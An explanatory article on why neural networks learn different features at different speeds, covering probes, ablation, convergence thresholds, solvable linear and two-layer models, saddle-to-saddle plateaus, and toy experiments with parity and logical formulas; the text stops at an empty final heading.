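# How one neural network learns different features at different speeds, and what this means for judging it before training ends

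## Features, checkpoints and what it means to have learned something

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training sets those values by running the network on examples and correcting its errors, in thousands or millions of small adjustments called steps. The network learns some tasks much sooner than others. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small networks on eight kinds of task at once, each at three levels of difficulty. One network, with 7.4 million weights, could copy a string of eight digits correctly at least half the time by step 500. It needed 56,000 steps, 112 times as many, to do as well at multiplying two two-digit numbers. Someone who tested it at step 10,000 would have found a network that copied digits and mostly failed at those products. People who judge a model before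 its training ends face the question of whether such a failure predicts anything about the finished network.

### How training proceeds

Training repeats a short cycle called a step. The network receives a batch of examples and produces an output for each. A formula then compares the outputs with the right answers and returns a single number, the loss, averaged over the examples. The loss is high when the outputs are poor. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and every weight then moves slightly in the direction that lowers it. The size of the move depends on the learning rate, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as a multiplier on each adjustment.

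A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.61 nats.

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Image classifiers are usually trained for many epochs, while language models are often trained for only one. According to its model card, *pretraining priors d26 base*, a small language model from August 2026, was trained on 7.35 billion tokens in a single pass, which took 7,007 steps with batches of about a million tokens.

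The learning rate typically rises over a short warm-up and shrinks towards the end of a run. This shrinking, called learning-rate decay, usually lowers the loss. The data may change too. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its language models together with material from their training. It trains in stages that differ in both data and learning rate, as *Olmo 3* (2025) describes.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's weights at one point in training. Anyone who has the file can load it and test it like a finished model. According to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), Ai2 saves a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps and published 267 for one model. In the last stage of that model's training, the learning rate fell in a straight line to zero. A checkpoint from before that stage has had fewer training steps than the finished model and has also not gone through this decay.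 Much of the research on learning order uses another public family, the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. Each has 154 checkpoints from a run of 143,000 steps.

### What a feature is

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines a feature as an abstract, task-relevant property of an input. The feature's value for an input I is f(I), where f is some function. If the input is a sentence, f might return 1 if the sentence contains the word "cake" and 0 otherwise. Another f might return 1 if the sentence is grammatical and 0 otherwise, which takes far more computation.

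On this definition, a feature is a property of the input, and it exists whether or not any network can compute it. Because the feature f stays fixed while the weights change, we can ask *when* a network acquires it. Many interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks, use the word differently, for a recurring pattern in the network's own activity. "Internal feature" is a clearer name for that. A skill, such as adding two numbers, is a task that may depend on several features.

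### Three senses of "learned"

One example of a feature is "the subject of this sentence is plural". A language model that has learned it should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", not "is". The sentence includes the singular noun "cabinet" because a model that only matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly choose "is".

In the most obvious sense, a model has learned something when its output is right on new examples as well as on the training data. Researchers measure this by accuracy, the share of test questions the model answers correctly.

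In a second sense, the network has learned the feature if a researcher can read it from the network's activity. To test this, the researcher separately trains a simple classifier called a probe. They run the network on a few hundred sentences, record its internal activity for each as a list of numbers, and fit the probe to predict "singular" or "plural" from the list. If the probe succeeds on sentences it was not fitted to, the network's activity contains information about the feature.

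In the third, causal sense, a network has learned a feature if removing it from the network's activity, which researchers call ablation, harms performance. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) gives a clear example from a network trained to add long numbers. Ablating the carry (the digit passed to the next column) raised the test loss from less than a billionth to 0.031, while ablating a random direction left it almost unchanged. Ablating another feature that probes had found, concerning the first of the two numbers, made a significant difference on longer sums but not on shorter ones. A null result like the one on shorter sums is hard to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy of the information that the ablation missed.

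A probe can detect a feature inside a model before the model's outputs reflect it. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that a probe on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, less than half a percent of the way through training. At that point, the model's own choice between the two verb forms was still no better than chance.

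Readability is the weakest of the three as evidence of learning. Lampinen and colleagues note that a probe could read a very simple feature, the value of a single input, from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Random weights scramble the input but preserve the information in it. In *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026), a study of geometric constraints, probes for one of two properties scored 0.72 to 0.74 on trained language models and 0.68 to 0.69 on the same architectures with random weights. So a probe's score means little unless we compare it with the score at step 0, as He and colleagues did.

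Even a feature that appears only through training may have no influence on the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a model will answer "true" or "false". When they ablated the internal features that the probe relied on most but that the model's answer was not especially sensitive to, the answer flipped in 6% of cases. When they ablated features that mattered to both the probe and the model, it flipped in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on how many features they removed.

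A feature's causal importance can also grow after it has formed. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed 51 long-lived internal features in the smallest Pythia model they studied. Thirty-seven were present by step 1,000, but the harm from removing the whole group kept rising over most of the run and reached 0.90 nats at the end. In a larger model the harm was substantial throughout, so the slow build-up may not occur in all models.

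For these reasons, some researchers require two of the senses to hold together. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) count a pattern of activity as representing a feature only if one can reliably decode the feature from the pattern and if intervening on the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. For judging a model by its test scores, though, the first sense is what matters, and the other two are useful mainly as possible early signs of it.

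### Putting a date on learning

Accuracy on a skill usually rises along a curve, often a noisy one, so saying when the network learned the skill requires choosing a level of accuracy that counts as learned. The convergence time of a feature or skill is the training time after which accuracy has reached that level. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare two ways to choose this level. Below, a(t) is the accuracy at step t.

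- With an absolute threshold, the convergence time is the first checkpoint at which a(t) exceeds a fixed value, such as 80%, that is the same for every model.
- With a relative threshold, it is the first checkpoint at which a(t) reaches a fixed fraction, such as nine tenths, of that model's own best accuracy.

Suppose two models end training at their best scores on a skill, one at 30% and the other at 90%. Under a relative threshold of nine tenths of the best score, the first model counts as having learned the skill when it reaches 27%, and the second when it reaches 81%. Under an absolute threshold of 80%, the second model learns the skill at almost the same point in training, but the first never learns it.

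The relative threshold marks only when a model had made most of the progress it would ever make on a skill. Every model passes it eventually, including one that never rises above guessing. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is why the two definitions gave such different results. With an absolute threshold of 80%, models from different families acquired skills in similar orders, but with relative thresholds the orders were substantially less similar. Relative thresholds also can't be used to judge at a checkpoint whether a model has learned a skill yet, because nobody knows its best accuracy until the run is over.

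An absolute threshold must be well above the accuracy that guessing achieves. Billa used 50%, held for three checkpoints in a row so that one lucky score would not count. That is demanding for copying eight digits, but a network can get about 50% by guessing whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, so the date for that task means much less. The dates also depend on the measure. When Billa replaced accuracy with the probability the network gave to the right answer, and used the midpoint of that curve as the threshold, the dates came 3 to 15 times earlier, when accuracy was typically between 0% and 15%. No date can be more precise than the gap between checkpoints, which in Billa's runs grew from 100 steps early in training to 2,000 late in training.

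### What an average hides

Most reports on a training run give one number, either the loss or a mean score over many tests. A checkpoint with nine skills at 95% accuracy and a tenth at 5% would average 86%, the same as a checkpoint with all ten skills at 86%. With an absolute threshold of 80%, the first checkpoint has learned nine of the skills and the second has learned all ten. If further training raises the first checkpoint's tenth skill from 5% to 95%, the average rises by only nine points.

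Learning is harder to see in the loss, which averages over every prediction, because most predictions have nothing to do with any given skill. If a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and mastering it cuts the loss on those tokens by 2 nats, the overall loss falls by only 0.002 nats. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that abrupt gains of this sort occur throughout training, and that a smooth loss curve conceals them because it compresses all variation into a single number. This is a reason for caution about reading a plateau in the loss as a sign that learning has stalled, a habit that *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) describes.

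An average can hide losses behind gains in the same way. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenR1-7B, a model with extra training in mathematical reasoning, with the model it started from. After the extra training, the score on a set of olympiad problems rose from 42.5% to 56.6%. But on 9.2% of the problems, the original model was right and the new one was wrong.

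### Two ways to misjudge a checkpoint

A network that scores poorly on a skill at a checkpoint may still learn it later in training, and one that scores well may lose it before training ends. An evaluator who assumes that the score will last may therefore underestimate or overestimate the finished model.

Both errors were possible on a single test in Billa's study, a set of puzzles about putting objects in order from a list of clues. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 0% up to step 10,000, then 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. The 410-million-parameter model reached 28% at step 100,000 and later dropped to 4%. This is one task with one run of each model, so it shows that the errors can happen, but not how often.

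Late gains can also come from a change in the training. *How2Everything* (2026) reports scores for Ai2's OLMo 2 7B on a test of writing how-to instructions. The score rose from 0.09 to 10.43 over more than 900,000 steps of the main stage, then jumped to 22.29 after the next stage. A forecast extending the earlier curve would have been far too low. The data and learning rate both changed at that point, so the scores alone don't show which caused the jump.

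Memorised text is the clearest example of a model losing something it learned earlier in training. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of language models for studying memorisation, includes models trained on the same passages 256 times during one part of training. Their recall of those passages rose with each repetition, peaked after the last one, and then declined as training continued on other text.

There is evidence that networks lose the ability to solve some reasoning problems during training, but it is easy to overstate. Li and colleagues saved eight checkpoints in each of several fine-tuning runs and counted the questions that some checkpoint answered correctly and the final one did not. The share ranged from 6.4% to 56.1% across models and tests. The highest figures come from GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test, where eight independent guesses would include at least one right answer about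 90% of the time. Much of the apparent forgetting on GPQA could therefore be lucky guesses that the final checkpoint did not repeat. The figures for MATH-500, where guessing is much less likely to succeed, are between 6.4% and 29.8% and are better evidence of forgetting. Early stopping, which keeps an earlier checkpoint once error on held-out data stops improving, protects against some forgetting but also gives up whatever the network would have learned afterwards.

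## Mathematical models of why features are learned at different speeds

One feature can take a hundred times as long to learn as another, and knowing why helps in estimating how much more a network would have learned if training hadn't stopped early. A few networks are simple enough to solve exactly, which gives a formula for each feature's convergence time. The formulas show several separate causes of delay. An input may vary too little or be only weakly connected to the output. A skill may come up rarely in the data or need several weights to be right at once. None of these networks is much like a language model, so the assumptions behind each result matter as much as the result.

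### Linear regression

In linear regression, the model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are two inputs, centred on zero, that vary independently, and that training lowers the average squared error. Let λ be the variance of one input, which measures how widely its values spread, and let η be the learning rate. Each training step then removes a fraction ηλ of the remaining error in that input's weight. If the weight starts at zero, the share of the distance to its final value that it has covered after t steps is

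1 − (1 − ηλ)^t.

If ηλ is 0.1 for the first input and 0.001 for the second, their weights need 29 and 2,995 steps, respectively, to cover 95% of the distance to their final values. The number of steps doesn't depend on the final value of the weight, so an input that varies little is slow to learn even if it matters a great deal to the answer.

The loss barely reflects the second weight's slow progress, because an error in a weight adds to the loss in proportion to the variance of that weight's input. If both weights have the same target value, the first input accounts for 100/101 of the starting loss. By step 29, the loss has fallen by 98.8%, but the second weight has moved less than 3% of the way to its target. With noisy labels, such differences in learning speed can also make test error rise and then fall again during training.

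When the inputs are correlated, the formula applies instead to combinations of them given by the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, and λ is each eigenvector's eigenvalue.

Raising the learning rate does not solve the problem of the slow weight, because training diverges once ηλ exceeds 2 for the input with the largest variance. Beyond that point, each step overshoots by more than the error it was correcting. The limit is tighter when the model trains on one example at a time. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) shows that the sum of all the variances then limits the step size, so adding high-variance inputs slows the learning of low-variance ones.

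### A second layer of weights

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved the learning dynamics of a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity between them. Such a network can compute only what a single layer can, but it learns very differently. The solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which removes the cause of delay in the regression example.

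This leaves the table of correlations between inputs and outputs. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, splits the table into independent patterns called modes. Each mode links a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs, and its strength s measures how much of the table it accounts for. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates this with four items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) and their properties. One mode separates animals from plants, and a weaker one separates the canary from the salmon.

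Let c be the strength with which the first layer carries a mode to the hidden units, and d the strength with which the second layer carries it on to the output. The whole network then carries the mode with strength a = cd, and training should raise a to s. The gradient for each layer contains the other layer's strength as a factor:

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

Here τ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate rises. If c and d start equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into one:

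τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

When a is close to zero, its growth is slow because the right-hand side contains a as a factor. As a grows, so does its speed, until a comes close to s and the second factor shuts the growth down. With a starting value a₀, the solution is an S-curve:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

Setting a to s/2 gives the time at which the network has half learned the mode:

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1)

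This time is roughly inversely proportional to the strength of the mode, because the logarithm changes slowly. For example, if one mode has s = 4, another has s = 1, and both start at a₀ = 0.001, the network has half learned the strong mode at 1.04τ and the weak one at 3.45τ. The last column of the table gives the remaining squared error as a share of the initial error, counting only the error that a linear network can remove.

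| Time | Strong mode learned | Weak mode learned | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0τ | 43% | 0.7% | 37% |
| 1.5τ | 98% | 2% | 5.7% |
| 2.0τ | 100% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 3.0τ | 100% | 29% | 3.0% |
| 4.0τ | 100% | 75% | 0.4% |
| 5.0τ | 100% | 96% | 0.01% |

At 1.5τ the squared error has fallen by about 94%, and over the next 0.5τ it falls by less than half a percentage point. The weak mode grows exponentially throughout this plateau, by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.5τ, but it is still too small to noticeably affect the total error.

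A single layer of weights trained on the same data would learn both modes at the same rate and reach 95% of each at 3τ. So the ordering in this model comes from depth, not from the inputs as it did in the regression example.

Networks often learn the broad modes first. Saxe and colleagues generated data from a branching tree, in which items on nearby branches share more properties. They found that splits near the root produce stronger modes than splits near the tips, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. However, a finer distinction can have the stronger mode and be learned first if items in neighbouring categories are sufficiently different.

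Some patterns are too weak for the network to learn, however long it trains. The same paper derives a threshold below which the network does not detect a category hidden in a large, noisy table of items and properties. In a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category with 40 items and 40 properties lies above the threshold, while one with 30 of each lies below it. At an early checkpoint, the network would score near zero on both, but more training would help only with the larger category. Learning the smaller one would require different data.

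The solution depends on a small learning rate, small starting weights, layers that start in balance and modes that barely interact at the start. Small random weights approximately satisfy the last two conditions. Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network, with the S-shaped tanh function in its hidden units, on 32 items from a tree of this kind. Its learning curves roughly followed the formula, though the researchers warned that the match was "likely to be problem dependent".

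### Predictions that get worse before they get better

In the four-item example, the network's output for "salmon" and "can fly" starts near zero, which is correct, then rises and later returns to zero. Saxe and colleagues call such temporary errors illusory correlations, after false beliefs children sometimes hold, such as that worms have bones.

This happens because each prediction is a sum of contributions from several modes, which the network learns at different times. Suppose the table uses 1 for "has the property" and 0 for "lacks it". The strongest mode is the same for all four items, and since one in four can fly, it adds 0.25 to the prediction that the salmon can fly. The animal–plant mode adds another 0.25, because half the animals can fly. The canary–salmon mode subtracts 0.5, bringing the total back to zero.

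The strengths of these three modes are in the ratio 2.65:1.73:1. With those values and a starting strength of 0.0001, the network half learns the modes at 1.9τ, 2.8τ and 4.6τ. The wrong prediction peaks at about 0.43, near 3.5τ, and drops below 0.05 only at 5.7τ. Total error falls throughout, because the first two modes improve other predictions by more than they harm this one. On a test of this one fact, the network would get worse for more than half of the first 5.7τ, with no change in the data and nothing wrong with the training.

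Saxe and colleagues prove that a single-layer network never does this, but their proof assumes uncorrelated inputs. With correlated inputs, even linear regression can temporarily rely on an irrelevant input. Suppose two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the correct output depends only on the first. Training quickly learns the sum of the inputs, which varies a lot, and slowly learns their difference, which varies little, so for a while the model gives weight to both inputs. The weight on the irrelevant input peaks at 0.40, when the weight on the relevant input has reached only 0.55 of its final value of 1. The irrelevant weight then takes about 20 times as long to fall below 0.02 as it took to reach its peak.

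*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives the time of the peak for a model of this kind as ln(λ₊/λ₋)/(λ₊ − λ₋), where λ₊ and λ₋ are the larger and smaller eigenvalues. The paper also notes that stopping at the peak can be useful when two features are strongly correlated, because it leaves the model less reliant on the feature it learns more slowly, though with a few percent of excess loss. Stopping there gains almost nothing when the correlation is weak.

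### Rare skills

A network learns a skill only from examples that require it, so rarer skills tend to take longer to learn. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) calculates this delay for a set of artificial tasks. Each input begins with a few control bits that select one of five tasks. Each task is to determine whether three particular bits, among 32 others, contain an odd or even number of ones. The tasks are equally hard, but the k-th most common one appears in proportion to 1/k^1.6, so the first makes up 59% of the examples and the fifth 4.5%.

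In their model, as in the two-layer linear network, the strength of each skill is a product of two weights, and each skill follows an S-curve. The time to half learn a skill is

T = ln(S/R₀ − 1) / (2ηpS),

where p is the skill's frequency, S the strength it should reach and R₀ its starting strength. A skill that is half as frequent takes twice as long, and the fifth task takes 13 times as long as the first. Each task also counts towards the loss in proportion to its frequency. A network with the first four skills and none of the fifth would have cut its loss by 95%.

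Nam and colleagues then trained an ordinary two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units on the tasks. They fitted one constant of their model to the curve for the first skill, and the model predicted when the other four would appear. They measured skill on a continuous scale, so the S-shape does not come from scoring answers as right or wrong.

Kangaslahti and colleagues describe abrupt gains beneath a smooth loss curve, and the model also accounts for this pattern. With a very long list of skills and the same frequencies, the S-curves add up to a loss proportional to T^(−0.375), which falls by about 23% with each doubling of training time.

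This is good evidence that differences in frequency alone can make a network learn skills at different times. It is weaker evidence about natural data, where rare skills may also be harder. The solvable model starts with each parity function built in and only has to increase its strength, whereas the real network had to learn which three bits mattered. The fitted constant can account for the difficulty of finding those bits only because it is the same for every task.

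### Skills with several parts

The S-curves in both of these models come from a product of two weights. Some network components involve longer products. An attention head, which moves information between positions in a text in a transformer, has four weight matrices and is of little use unless all four are roughly right. Improving one matrix while the others are wrong barely lowers the loss, so the gradient on each is weak.

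When factors start small, multiplying more of them together can greatly slow learning. Suppose the output is the product of n equal factors, each starting at 0.01, and the target output is 1. Each factor x then changes at the rate x^(n−1) · (1 − x^n). With one factor, x reaches 0.5 after 0.7 units of time. With two factors it takes 4 units, with three it takes 98, and with four about 5,000. For most of that time the output stays close to zero, and then it rises abruptly.

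These figures depend heavily on the starting values. If every factor started close to 1, there would be hardly any delay. Similarly, Saxe and colleagues found that a special choice of starting weights keeps the extra delay in linear networks finite, however deep the network is. The calculation is therefore best read as a reason why a skill with many parts can show no progress for a long time, not as a forecast for any particular skill.

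### Plateaus between stages

The loss in these models often falls in steps, with long flat stretches in between. On a flat stretch, the weights are close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but a small change to the weights in some directions would lower the loss. The weights move away slowly because the gradient near such a point is tiny. The loss then drops quickly as the weights move to the next saddle point, a pattern known as saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

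The sequence is known precisely for two-layer linear networks. According to *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026), the network near each saddle point has learned the strongest few modes and almost nothing of the rest. The time the network spends near each saddle point grows with ln(1/ρ), where ρ is the size of the starting weights, but the drop to the next saddle point takes about the same time for any ρ. Smaller starting weights therefore make the steps look sharper.

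Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended this picture to other kinds of network. They proved that if a small network has zero gradient at some setting of its weights, a wider network of the same design has settings that compute the same function and also have zero gradient. For example, the extra units can have zero weights or duplicate existing ones. They also proved that two units with identical weights get identical gradients, so they stay identical. A wide network can therefore behave for a long time like a network with one unit, then like one with two, and so on. On this account, a function is simple if a few units are enough to compute it.

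In these models, units join one at a time for two reasons. In linear networks, stronger modes in the data grow faster. In a simplified form of attention, the stages are separated by differences in the starting weights. Each unit grows roughly according to dv/dt = v², so a small head start becomes a large one. If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the second has reached only 0.08 when the first reaches 1. Which unit grows first, and how long the wait is, therefore depends partly on chance.

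Zhang and colleagues used simulations to check the different predictions of the two mechanisms. Making all modes equally strong removed the plateaus between stages in the linear network, but only shortened them in the attention model. Adding attention heads also shortened the plateaus, because the gaps between neighbouring starting values are smaller when there are more random values. Widening the linear network had little effect. Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both models.

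It is unclear how much of this holds for large networks. The proofs about zero-gradient solutions cover deep networks, but the analysis of how training moves between them covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues offer a conjecture and some simulations. Networks with tanh units probably don't follow the theory's pattern in general, and networks with large random starting weights usually don't.

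Complete proofs for nonlinear networks are recent and narrow. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) presents the first full description of stage-by-stage learning in networks that use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The description applies to two-layer networks whose training examples are at right angles to one another. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) covers deep networks, but its main result concerns the escape from the first saddle point, where all the weights are zero. None of these results covers a full-sized transformer with ordinary starting weights, so a plateau in a language model's loss may or may not be caused by a saddle point.

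### Which features come first in nonlinear networks

In a linear network, the features that can be learned are known in advance, because they are the modes of the correlation table. A nonlinear network builds new features out of earlier ones, so the set of features it can learn changes during training. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) proposes Neural LoFi, a simplified version of training in which one can still work out the order in which features are learned.

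Neural LoFi builds the network one layer at a time. A candidate feature φ is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, with a fixed limit on the size of the weights. Its score is the absolute value of the average of yφ² over the training examples, where y is the label. A separate step selects the feature with the largest average of yφ. The layer keeps the highest-scoring features and passes them through a random nonlinear function, and the next layer builds its candidate features from the results. The method is called "low-degree" because it uses only the first and second powers of φ. In the early phase of training that the method imitates, a higher score means faster exponential growth, much as a larger s does in a linear network.

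With limited data, every score contains noise. Dandi and colleagues argue that a feature emerges when its true score is well above the highest score that noise alone could give any candidate. The noise shrinks as the number of examples grows, so features with higher scores emerge with fewer examples. In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, individual features emerged at close to the predicted numbers of examples.

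The theory also explains how a feature that is too hard to learn at first can become easy later. In one artificial problem, the label depends on a quadratic function of some hidden variables, which are themselves quadratic functions of d inputs. A method that keeps its features fixed needs at least on the order of d⁴ examples to do better than guessing. Neural LoFi finds the hidden variables first and needs only about d^2.5 examples. For 100 inputs, ignoring constant factors, this is 100,000 examples instead of 100 million.

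These predictions are about the number of examples, and converting them into training steps requires a further assumption. The derivation also assumes that the layers are trained separately and that each layer's starting weights are far smaller than those of the layer below, and it holds only for a short time. Dandi and colleagues describe the link between this setting and ordinary deep learning as a hypothesis.

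In ordinary training all layers change together, and this affects which features the network can find. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) extends the original model so that later layers influence earlier ones. It scores a lower-layer feature together with a response in the layer above by averaging the product of the label, the feature and the response. This score can detect a feature that the original score misses completely.

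For example, let a, b and c be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let the label be ab(1 + c). When c is −1, the label is 0 whatever a and b are, so c works as a switch. Neither c nor its product with a or with b correlates with the label, so the original score provides no signal for learning c. The product ab does correlate with the label. Once the network computes ab, it can easily detect c, because the average of the label times ab times c is 1. This is a simple case of one skill depending on another, and it means that a feature with no measurable signal at one checkpoint may acquire one later in the same run.

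### Other starting points and optimizers

Most of these results assume a network that starts with almost no knowledge and learns by plain gradient descent. Changing either assumption can change the order of learning.

Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a network that already has all but one of the features it needs. The neuron for the missing feature starts with very small weights, and the output weights adapt much faster than the hidden ones. A neuron's direction then changes at a speed inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a neuron a hundredth the size of the others turns 10,000 times as fast. This allows the new feature to form while the old ones stay almost fixed, whereas small weights delayed learning in the linear network. Meanwhile, the output weights on the old features move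 away from their correct values to make up for the missing feature, and return once the network has learned it. The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs and features at right angles to one another.

The choice of optimizer can reverse the order in which features are learned. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) is about how optimizers differ in their bias towards simple solutions. Muon, a recent alternative to gradient descent, adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that the matrix changes by about the same amount in every direction. If Muon trained an idealised version of the two-layer linear network, c and d would grow at the same constant speed for every mode, and each mode would be complete at a time proportional to √s. With two modes of strengths 4 and 1, the network would finish learning the weaker mode when it had learned only a quarter of the stronger one. A forecast of what an unfinished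 network will learn next therefore has to account for the optimizer as well as the data.

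## Experiments in which the features are known in advance

The formulas for learning speed are exact only for idealised networks. To find out whether ordinary networks also learn features at separate times, researchers build artificial tasks. They choose the features the network must compute, generate the data, and measure accuracy on each feature throughout training. Because they know every feature in the task, they can tell whether a flat score means that the network has learned everything or that it is about to learn something else. They can't tell this with natural text or photographs, because nobody has a full list of the features in them.

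### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen and colleagues trained a four-layer network with two outputs on lists of 32 bits. One output had to copy a particular input bit, and the other had to give the parity of four other bits (1 if an odd number of them were 1, and 0 otherwise). The remaining 27 bits were noise.

Parity is hard to learn because knowing three of the four bits doesn't help predict the answer. The last bit is equally likely to make the count odd or even. The copied bit predicts its output on its own, so the network can start learning it from the first training step.

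The network learned to copy the bit almost at once and learned parity much more slowly. By the end of training, its accuracy on new inputs, averaged over ten runs, was 100% for both. Someone who stopped a run when copying was perfect and parity was still at chance would have measured an average accuracy of 75% across the two outputs. They might have wrongly concluded that the network was too small to compute parity or that the data gave too little information about it, but the same network learned parity from the same data with more training.

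The network represented the easy feature more strongly than parity even after accuracy on both had reached 100%. Lampinen and colleagues recorded the activity of the last hidden layer and fitted a regression that predicted this activity from the value of one feature. The share of the variance that the regression explained measures how strongly the network represents that feature. The easy feature's share was far larger than parity's, and it kept growing long after the network had learned the feature, most noticeably while accuracy on parity was improving fastest.

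Someone inspecting the finished network could therefore miss parity. Researchers often simplify a network's activity by keeping only the few directions in which it varies most, called principal components. Lampinen and colleagues found that the network still copied the bit perfectly with only two components, but its parity answers stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

The easy feature might dominate because it is easy or because the network learns it first. To separate the two explanations, the researchers trained a network until it had learned parity, and only then added the easy feature. The gap narrowed somewhat, but the easy feature still dominated, so learning order alone does not explain its dominance.

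The gap could also have arisen because a network can compute parity by several routes with different intermediate results, which a regression on the final value of parity misses. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a separate label for each of the 16 combinations of the four bits. Any function of the four bits is a weighted sum of these labels, so the new regression captured every intermediate result that used only those bits. The gap was still large in networks trained on both features together, but it vanished in networks trained on parity first, a few of which showed a slight bias towards parity, the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the gap arises both because networks learn hard features later and because there are more ways to represent those features.

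The strength of a feature in a finished network is a poor guide to when the network learned it. In a test with artificial images of coloured, textured shapes, two types of image network learned colour most easily and shape most slowly. One type also represented colour most strongly, but the other, which has shortcut connections that carry information past some layers, represented shape most strongly. In training with the Adam optimizer, dropout, which switches off random units during training, could also give hard features a slight advantage by the end. Earlier in the same kind of run, the easy features dominated even when the network was already accurate on the hard ones.

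### Two patterns that only work together

A network may also need two internal features for a single answer and learn one well before the other. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) studies networks whose features are visible in the weights. Each network has to decide whether a logical formula, made of clauses joined by "or", is true. A clause is true when four particular inputs are all 1. Each hidden neuron has one weight for each of the four inputs in a clause, and the signs of these weights form a pattern.

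The network computes its answer mostly with two patterns of weights. In the positive pattern, all four weights are positive, and the neuron pushes the answer towards "true". For a given clause, the neuron is most active when all four inputs are 1. But it usually handles several clauses, so it may also respond to four 1s that belong to different clauses.

The negative pattern helps correct such mistakes. It has one positive weight and three negative ones, and its neuron pushes the answer towards "false". Suppose the weights are 2, −1, −1 and −1, with an added constant of 1. If all four inputs are 1, the total is 0 and the neuron stays inactive. If the last input is 0 instead, the total is 1, and the neuron lowers the network's confidence that the clause is true.

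The researchers who introduced this kind of task timed the two patterns in a network with 32 hidden neurons and a formula with four clauses, training it for 20 epochs and averaging the counts over ten runs. The positive pattern became much more common within the first epoch and stopped spreading after the second, when the error was still about 55%. Many of the neurons that push towards "false" had two positive and two negative weights for a clause, which works less well. The error disappeared only when the negative pattern had replaced much of this arrangement. The delay surprised the researchers because in some other cases the positive neurons alone can come close to computing the formula.

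The researchers call the 55% figure training error, so it refers to the examples the network was trained on. It is probably not the share of wrong answers, because half the examples were true and half were false, so guessing would get only 50% wrong. It may be the loss. A loss of 0.55 corresponds to a typical probability of about 58% for the right answer. If so, the network at epoch 2 was only slightly better than guessing, even though one of its two main patterns was complete.

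Someone judging the network by its error at epoch 2 would have concluded that it had learned very little. Someone tracking only the positive pattern would have seen that pattern settle and might have concluded that learning was over. Someone who knew about both patterns could have made a better forecast, but only because the experimenters had worked out what the finished network would look like.

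More training does not remove every error in this task, because a network can represent only a limited number of positive patterns. With 32 neurons and 32 inputs, the limit is roughly 64 patterns, divided among the clauses. Networks began to make errors when the average fell below about two patterns per clause, at around 32 clauses. An error partway through training may therefore come from too little training or too few neurons, and its size is not enough to tell which.

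Bebchuk and Shavit add that the random starting weights contain hints of where patterns will form, because the weights in those places often come close to matching the eventual patterns. But patterns did not form in other places that looked just as promising at the start, mostly on neurons crowded with several clauses.

In one run, researchers kept only the largest 25% of the trained hidden-layer weights, reset them to their starting values and set the rest to zero. This network had an accuracy of 0.856 before retraining and 0.963 after it. That was close to the full network's 0.978, but the retrained network's patterns were in different places. So finding a pattern on a particular neuron early in training is weak evidence that it will still be there at the end, even if the network learns the clause.

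### The domino effect

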